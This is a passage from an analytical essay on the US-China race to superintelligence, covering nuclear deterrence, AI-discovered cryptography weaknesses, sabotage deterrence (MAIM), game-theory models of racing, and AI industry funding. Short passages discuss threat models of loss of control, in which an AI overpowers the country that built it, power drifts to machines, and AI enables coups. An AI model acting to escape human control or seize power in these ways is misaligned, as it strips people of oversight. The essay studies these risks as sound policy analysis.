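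Aschenbrenner also imagines billions of drones, which would let a country turn industrial output into military strength without recruiting anyone. The drones would need power and transport, and the enemy would be looking for them. Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers on land, because attackers must cross open ground where better sensors can spot them. A RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), advises the American military to use AI for mass (large numbers), deception, cyber resilience and mission command, which lets junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. Most of these uses would also help a weaker force survive an attack by a stronger one.

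A short lead could probably matter most in autonomous forces and better targeting. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon accepts that early users of military AI may be able to seize territory that matters less than survival. He gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a serious American defeat, but it would not give China control over the United States.

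### What Fearon's argument leaves open

Fearon cites North Korea as evidence that nuclear weapons can offset enormous inferiority. Its population is 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, such a country would have needed another great power's protection to hold off a determined great power, but now nobody can safely invade North Korea. Fearon compares a major conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the two sides bid by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one, and people generally care more about their own country's survival than foreigners care about conquering it.

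Fearon's argument is strong against each of the five routes because the attacker has to close off every means of retaliation, while the defender needs only one that works. It is weaker on timing, because moving submarines or developing a new torpedo takes years, and a government with only a month's warning could do very little of this. He acknowledges that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation.

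Fearon also refuses to argue about an AI with unlimited hypothetical powers. If an AI could do anything that physics allows, he says, then no defence makes sense, and neither does racing, since nobody could trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but a defence ministry can't plan with it, whereas engineers can at least check what Fearon's countermeasures rely on.

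Leaders may not believe Fearon even if he is right. Rendall and colleagues argue that groundless worries about a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. A government that thinks it is about to lose its deterrent has a reason to use it, or threaten to, while it still can. Its rival, knowing this, has a reason to move sooner. Fearon concedes that such mutual fear is a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned first strike.

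Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why AI could make such a crisis worse. Satellites can count missiles, but nobody has a reliable way to measure AI capabilities, so two governments can disagree about who is stronger. One may enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks. A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might also let machines make launch decisions, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was designed to allow, even if governments now promise to keep humans in control.

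Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before human-level AI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and rivals who fear for their deterrents are unlikely to be open.

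### How long a secret lasts

Theft could end a military lead, like an economic one, before it became decisive. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that if China stole a model able to do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might overtake the United States by being less careful. Bostrom was less worried about imitators, because he thought even a rival watching the leader closely might need months to switch to the leader's methods, which could be too long to catch up if AI was improving explosively.

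The nuclear precedent suggests that espionage can shorten a military lead. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, until the Soviet Union, helped by its agents in the Manhattan Project, tested its own in 1949. The American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

A current case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and records secret. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on the subject. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, reports that American developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, had told the government of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies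 did not name the affected systems. They judged there was no immediate and widespread threat, but expected these AI capabilities to spread, including to criminals and America's adversaries.

The NSA separately used stronger language the same day, calling the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also told them to remove several older methods, some of which many websites use.

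The size of the lead is unknown. A Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, quotes no one who could say how important the findings were. A US official told the Journal only that the warning was not about the highly theoretical result Anthropic published that week. It is also unclear whether Chinese researchers have found the same weaknesses.

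The time needed for repairs is easier to judge. In June an executive order required the US government's most important systems to adopt new ways of exchanging encryption keys by the end of 2030 and new digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). These deadlines were already about five years earlier than many organisations expected. If Chinese developers are only months behind, they could make the same discoveries years before the United States finishes replacing its vulnerable systems. A country that is first to find a weakness in codes everybody uses therefore also learns that its own systems are exposed.

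It may also be an opportunity, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and could use the same discoveries for both. The agency says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Better encryption cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied, so even a brief lead in code-breaking could expose years of old secrets. Reading them would greatly help a government in a crisis, but would not in itself destroy a rival's submarines.

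### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A government that fears a rival's success might try to wreck the rival's project instead of trying to finish first. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a bid for superintelligence endangers other countries whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the winner can dominate them, and if the winner loses control of its AI, everyone may suffer. Other states will therefore sabotage the project before it is complete and, knowing this, no state will make an all-out attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and say it is already the default, because AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. They use it to argue against an American Manhattan Project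 for superintelligence, which satellites could easily detect and to which China would respond. They do not expect the stalemate to last for decades, but hope it would give states a reason to accept inspections and agree on how to proceed.

For MAIM to work, governments have to know when a rival's project has become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a data centre's code and report only whether it broke the rules. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of an earlier RAND critique, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attack. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, before anyone knew the results of the training run it was attacking, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens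 a response to an unmistakable nuclear attack.

The sabotage must also do enough damage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But the RAND co-author argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are less drastic, but Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether they would do enough damage.

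Better security could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects could resist hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. This is a lot to ask of governments that are also trying to stop rivals from stealing their models. After the cryptography announcement, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that AI companies should secure their models like national security assets.

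Escalation is the other difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They want both sides to make these steps clear in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want both sides to build data centres far from cities.

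Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, considers in the collection by Kreps and colleagues how a state could deter attacks on its AI projects. A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race, since it might be glad to see both sides' projects destroyed. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take a queen. A threat of much harsher retaliation may not be believable after a small attack, and after a covert attack the victim may not know whom to punish. An attack small enough to hide will probably do less damage, though. This suggests that a state would be most likely to use sabotage that delays a rival without stopping it.

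It is unclear whether a government would attack another to prevent it from building an AI, but there are precedents for considering such an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries acquired nuclear weapons.

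*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that push states towards preventive war and applies them to human-level AI. In a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND found that the danger depends heavily on what leaders believe about the technology. According to the newsletter Import AI, telling politicians that AI may transform the balance of power could prepare them for that change, but could also make them more willing to attack.

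Rendall and colleagues think disbelief has so far made preventive war less likely, because superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many policymakers. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They are less sure what would happen if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They are more uneasy about Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory.

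Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies reach human-level AI first, then steal or copy the results and use them better. In that case, sabotage would destroy the work that China hoped to take. He also warns that a country that already had human-level AI could attack others to stop them from getting it.

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy that does not depend on winning the race or sabotaging the leader. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled forces, however fast the technology develops. A country that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to attack the leader.

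## Why rivals might race even when both would be safer not to

A government that fears coming second may race even if it knows that racing is dangerous and wishes nobody would. It would have less reason to race if it expected its country to survive coming second. Each government's best choice depends on what its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show when the danger is great enough to deter both countries from racing.

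### Three games from one set of payoffs

Suppose two countries must each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. The winner of a race gains 10 points and the loser loses 10. If there is a disaster, such as people losing control of the AI, each country loses 100, whichever caused it. If both hold back, each gains 3 from slower progress. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

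Let q be the risk of disaster if one country races alone, and p the risk if both race. A lone racer wins unless there is a disaster, and two racers are equally likely to win. On average, a country then scores:

- 10(1 − q) − 100q if it races alone
- −10(1 − q) − 100q if it holds back while its rival races
- −100p if both race, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out
- 3 if both hold back

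| Risks | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 5%, p = 10% | 4.5 | 3 | −10 | −14.5 |
| q = 10%, p = 15% | −1 | 3 | −15 | −19 |
| q = 10%, p = 25% | −1 | 3 | −25 | −19 |

In the top row, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It scores 4.5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and −10 rather than −14.5 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and score −10, though both would have scored 3 by holding back. Promises to hold back would not help, because each country would gain by breaking its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which countries race to AGI even though they expect to lose by it. It argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work under those conditions, because they don't change the payoffs.

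In the middle row, racing alone scores −1, which is worse than the score when both countries hold back, so a country would rather hold back if its rival does. If the rival races, the country would rather race too, because racing scores −15 and holding back scores −19. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. There are two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both race, because in each case neither gains by switching alone. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back.

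The bottom row shows what game theorists call harmony. A second racer adds so much danger that a country does better to let its rival win than to join the race. Each country therefore holds back no matter what the other does, and they hardly need a treaty.

Adding five percentage points to each risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, and nobody can measure these risks that precisely. The choice therefore depends on what governments believe about the risks, and their beliefs may differ. Suppose Washington believes the top row is correct and Beijing believes the middle one is. Washington races, and so does Beijing, which would have held back if Washington had. Even if both believe the middle row, each may race because it thinks the other believes the top one. If both race and the bottom row is correct, they will end up with −25 each.

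### Where the dilemma stops

In this example, racing against a rival that holds back is the better choice only if q is below 7/110, or about 6.4 per cent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out the general rule for a simpler case in which mutual restraint is worth nothing. In that case, the threshold depends only on how bad a disaster is compared with how good winning is. The threshold is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if disaster is 99 times as bad.

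The harm from losing does not affect this threshold, although people who favour racing tend to emphasise it. It matters only when the rival is racing, because it makes holding back alone worse. A terrible defeat therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean a country needs more trust in its rival before it can hold back.

The threshold depends on the size of the prize. If winning were worth 5 rather than 10, a country would gain by racing against a restrained rival only if q were below 1.9 per cent. Any reason to doubt that the first country to build human-level AI would gain much, economically or militarily, is therefore also a reason to doubt that the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

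A reader of the post objected that the people who decide have their own payoffs, which can differ from their country's. A leader who hoped superintelligence would save them from dying of old age might value winning far more than their country should. The calculation treats each country as one person, which is a large simplification when presidents face elections every four years.

### What the published models found

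The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates the current contest. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of ability, then chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe.

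In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

As one would expect, enmity makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. Danger falls when ability counts for more, because a team then gains less by skipping precautions. The effect of information is more surprising. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the highest possible ability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

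| | Teams know nobody's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' abilities is dangerous because the leader can then work out how much care it can take and still win. At full enmity, when every team knows every other team's ability, the leader's level of care equals its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 0.3 of full care, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that is level with its rival takes no precautions.

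The exception is at low enmity, where making every team's ability public can reduce the danger. If two teams have half enmity and ability counts for little (0.4 instead of 2), the chance of disaster is 82 per cent when each team knows only its own ability and 73 per cent when everyone's is public. The chance is lowest, at 60 per cent, when no team knows any team's ability, including its own.

The model is about knowing how capable a rival is, but a government deciding whether to hold back also needs to know whether its rival has stopped. The model therefore supports secrecy less than it seems to. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. The teams in their model cannot choose to stop, and at full enmity they regard losing as no better than a disaster.

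Researchers at RAND allowed countries to choose a slower path. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two countries will reach AGI first. The first gets A and the other gets B. If only one speeds up, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either speeds up, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

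(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Each country speeds up if the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by the value of coming first, is greater than what it loses by speeding up. Otherwise the countries are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

Harmony never occurs in this model because it assumes the harm is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. Once its rival has sped up, a country may as well do the same. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a country racing alone can slow down when something looks wrong, while one with a rival just behind may feel it cannot. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption among the model's limitations.

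In a version of the model with many rounds, each round carries a chance that AGI arrives and ends the contest. Each country can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if it can detect cheating. The model suggests that an agreement to show restraint would be easier to keep while AGI still seems far away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, although governments feel the least need for an agreement when AGI seems distant.

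Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated rounds in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His model begins with a one-off contest between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each country does best by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds the mounting risks of misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous technology.

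Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, come closest to the three games above. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be before a country prefers to pause. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give a prisoner's dilemma or something like it if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the result is a stag hunt, and above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does. If the countries are less sure that superintelligence can be built, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a race is less likely.

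These thresholds make pausing look more attractive than it would be, because the model gives a country that pauses about an 18 per cent chance of beating an equal rival that races. A country that really stopped would have no chance. Two of the co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Neither point undermines the basic result that a large enough fear of disaster makes restraint in a country's own interest.

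Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the government safety institutes that followed the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. But the polls measure public rather than official concern, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of their main examples of official concern, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

### The case that racing defeats itself

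The models do not specify how large the risks are. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing must also accept that the risks are very large. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions, then describe three dangers a country would have to overcome to win.

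One risk is war, since a rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to attack while it still can. The United States could avoid this if China had not noticed the danger, but then China would not be racing. Secrecy could also prevent an attack, but such a large project would be very hard to hide. China might also hold off if it thought it had a good chance of winning, but if it was right, the race would be too close for the United States to spare any time for safety.

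Racing also risks loss of control. An AI that could overpower the strongest armies could also overpower the country that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if progress were extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up, but fast progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.

The last danger is a coup, which could happen even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. If the United States raced to protect democracy from China and won, it might lose its own democracy as a result.

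Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and its rival scores 0. These numbers illustrate their conclusion but do not prove it. Anyone who thinks winning alone would be much better than 2 can accept all three dangers and still favour racing.

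Katzke and Futerman also give an example that supports racing. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will then choose to build, despite the danger to everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the risk that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, and said that Nazi slavery would be better than gambling with the end of mankind. Restraint in Katzke and Futerman's example would not require such selflessness if inspections cut the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10 per cent, because it would then be the safer choice for the United States as well.

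In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country in a race can't rely on its engineers alone to make AI safe. Even if engineers made AI do what its makers intend, malicious people could still use it to seize power, and states could still go to war over it. Society might also break down under a series of shocks, or gradually hand over power to machines because each company and country felt it had to. Five independent dangers of this kind, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, would create a total risk of about 23 per cent.

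Racing also makes the engineers' task harder. Its supporters can reasonably say that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing development would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. They add that testing for dangerous behaviour is of little use if a country will not stop when a model fails. New laws and international agreements also take time, and better AI can speed them up only so much.

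In their payoff tables, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries score 2 if both race, then lower that score to 1 to reflect the dangers. The order of the outcomes stays the same, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They say they are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. Their case depends on the claim that no government can be certain of this, and that each can influence what the other does.

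In 2026, the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall, writing for students of international relations, named three dangers of a race: a rival may overtake the country that started it, the race may lead to war, or people may lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new because a battleship or a missile could not take over from the government that built it.

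People who urge their country to race often overlook the first danger. At most one country can win, and a country that starts a race gives its rival a reason to race too. In the stag hunt above, the country that starts the race gives up a certain payoff of 3 for an even chance of winning or losing, plus a 15 per cent risk of disaster. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put more effort into safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

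### If the rival will not hold back

The most obvious reason to race is that the rival may race anyway. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the worst outcome for a player is to hold back alone. Even a rival government with no ill intent might race because it is less afraid of AI or cannot believe that the other side has stopped.

Much depends on whether each country can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they note that inspections have worked best for weapons of that kind. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue instead that military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look into both a country's military and its commercial secrets. They propose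 that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example by using separate hardware.

Events since 2024 favour Vaynman and Volpe on this point. The most capable models are products that companies sell to ordinary customers, and the systems that might lead to superintelligence are the next versions of those products. By counting chips and measuring electricity use, inspectors could still tell whether a country was training very large models, but not what the models were for. An agreement that limited the size of all training runs would therefore be easier to check than one that banned only dangerous projects, but both countries would have to give up more.

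### Using a lead to buy time

Another reply is that a country can race first and be careful later. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China, then use it to prioritise safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. *The Bitter Struggle*, which he wrote with Tantum Collins, another former official, argues that democracies must not lose the contest but that how they win may matter most, according to a summary by its publisher, Penguin Random House. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* similarly argues that a tight race would carry the greatest risks and that every month of lead would help with safety.

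The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this view, because a leader takes more care the further ahead it is when every team knows everyone's ability. A lead might even end the race. Suppose q is 5 per cent and p is 10 per cent, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, but one country has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both race. The other country then scores −17.2 by racing and −14.5 by holding back, so it holds back.

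If the leader uses its lead to stop and work on safety, the follower again faces a rival that is holding back, and can score 4.5 instead of 3 by racing. In this example, the leader has room to slow down but not to stop. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern in some conditions, in which a cautious leader pauses and a follower races to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in people. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Governments face the same temptation, although they have more advisers and more to lose than the participants did.

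It also matters how the leader gets ahead. If it does so by skipping safety work, it takes on the risks that the lead was supposed to help it avoid. Depriving the rival of chips doesn't have this problem, but it may make the rival more hostile, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model makes everyone less careful. A lead of about 100 days, the size the Alibaba manager described, would not leave time for much safety research.

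A country with a large advantage may be able to adopt modest safety measures without losing much speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete measures safety campaigners demand would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that is roughly right, the United States could adopt those measures without waiting for a bigger lead. The estimate does not cover a full pause, which most supporters of a pause want both countries to join.

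### Whether a faster race could be steadier

In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps disputes the assumption that slower is safer. She sees a long period of uncertainty before AGI as the main danger, and points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and intentions contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also hopes that AGI itself would help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see, for example, how a rival might interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect their own economy. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She acknowledges that such systems could make errors and that leaders might trust them too much.

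Kreps assumes moderate openness, with governments able to see test results and how much computing power rivals use. She admits that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may suffer if its rival hides. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that openness may also make two hostile countries less careful if it shows them that they are almost level. Kreps's proposal would be safest between countries that already trusted each other somewhat.

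She also assumed, in September 2025, that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks too long. If AGI is only a few years away, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and there is less to gain from hurrying through it.

Miles Brundage's evidence in the same collection suggests that the extra speed might weaken safety precautions. He reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy allowing it to relax its safeguards if competitors did. He also reports that companies that had sometimes held back finished models for many months were giving outside testers only a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of this change, but attributes part of it to competition.

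## Companies or governments: who is building the technology

In Brundage's account, companies rather than government officials decided when they could relax their safeguards and how long outsiders could test a model. Whether governments are the ones racing depends partly on how much influence they have over such companies.

### Who pays

Investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into those in China, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute.

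The comparison leaves out China's guidance funds, through which the government invests in industries it favours. By one estimate, these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Even if they had invested all of it in the last ten of those years, at about $18 billion a year, adding that to the private total would still leave China with roughly a ninth of American investment.

Neither country's figure includes what big technology companies spend out of their own income. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in capital projects in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who tracks these budgets, puts the total at $720–740 billion in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Much of the money goes on data centres, though Amazon also builds warehouses. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84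 per cent more than a year earlier.

The US government has spent far less. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024. Anthropic raised four times as much in its November 2026 stock market listing, when it sold $81.3 billion of shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's annual AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but only to $1.8 billion.

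The two great American state programmes of the last century make a useful comparison. Their costs in today's money are approximate.

| Spending | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | US government | about $2 billion then, $35 billion today |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | US government | about $26 billion then, $300 billion today |
| Federal AI contracts and grants, 2013–24 | US government | $20.4 billion |
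| Funding of private US AI companies, 2025 | Investors | $285.9 billion |
| Capital spending by four US companies, 2026 | The companies | $720–740 billion (forecast) |

Four companies plan to spend more than twice as much in one year as Apollo cost over thirteen years. But Apollo's money had a single purpose, whereas much of the AI money pays for computers that run models for today's customers. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of it is for reaching human-level AI.

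### Who decides, and who owns the result

Private firms did much of the work on the Manhattan Project and Apollo too. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, and Grumman built the lunar lander. But the government set the goal, supervised the work and owned what they produced, and DuPont could not sell plutonium to other customers.

AI companies choose what to build, own the models and sell access to them around the world. Companies also lead Stargate, the largest project the US president has endorsed. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced it at the White House in January 2025, with a plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. The US government was not a partner, and the only state-backed partner was Abu Dhabi's MGX.

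The companies also set the target dates. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target is more precise than most government statements about winning a race. But OpenAI can change its date without anyone's approval, whereas Congress could hold NASA to Kennedy's deadline for the Moon.

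Chinese companies have similar ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that AGI is the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, goes further and describes AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. But Chinese developers have much less money than American ones. Transformer gives the example of Zhipu, which also wants to build AGI and raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says that Chinese developers are racing instead on efficiency, getting people to use AI, and putting it into machines.

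Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes that the race to AGI is mainly among companies headquartered in the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length. Spending figures support his conclusion, but model performance supports it less clearly, because Chinese models are closer to the leading models than their makers' budgets would suggest.

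### How far ahead the American models are

In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Models from the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. The Alibaba manager estimated in June that the gap was about 100 days.

A 2.7 per cent lead is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. On Arena, a popular ranking in which people choose between answers from two unnamed models, the leaders score around 1,500. A 2.7 per cent lead there would be about 40 points, which under the ranking's formula means people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That is a slight edge on everyday questions. The same two models might differ much more on a programming job that takes days, but people don't use such jobs to compare chatbots.

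By contrast, the same lag in days means a wider gap when progress is faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. If so, a percentage from March probably now overstates how close China is, even if the lag in days has not changed.

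The 100-day estimate comes from a company that sells models and may have a commercial interest in the figure. Rankings can include only models the public can use, so they miss finished models that American companies have sometimes held back for months.

The Next Web (2026) compared the 23-fold difference in investment with the 2.7 per cent difference in performance and asked whether the money was sustaining American leadership at all. The performance gap is small partly because it costs less to follow than to lead, especially for developers who train on the outputs of the leader's models. The larger investment also pays for chips to run more copies of a model, an advantage that rankings of individual models do not measure.

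### What hold governments have over the companies

A government can buy from an AI company or stop buying, examine models for security risks, and use the law to shut a company out of parts of the market. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government has told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

Washington has less influence as a buyer than one might expect, since Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, a tiny fraction of what investors were offering. Security reviews are a newer source of influence. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the whole government was handling Anthropic's Mythos model as "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. A White House accord with AI companies, in place since September, also encourages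 them to let in outside evaluators.

The clearest test of the government's power is its dispute with Anthropic, in which it used the law to exclude an American company from military work.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

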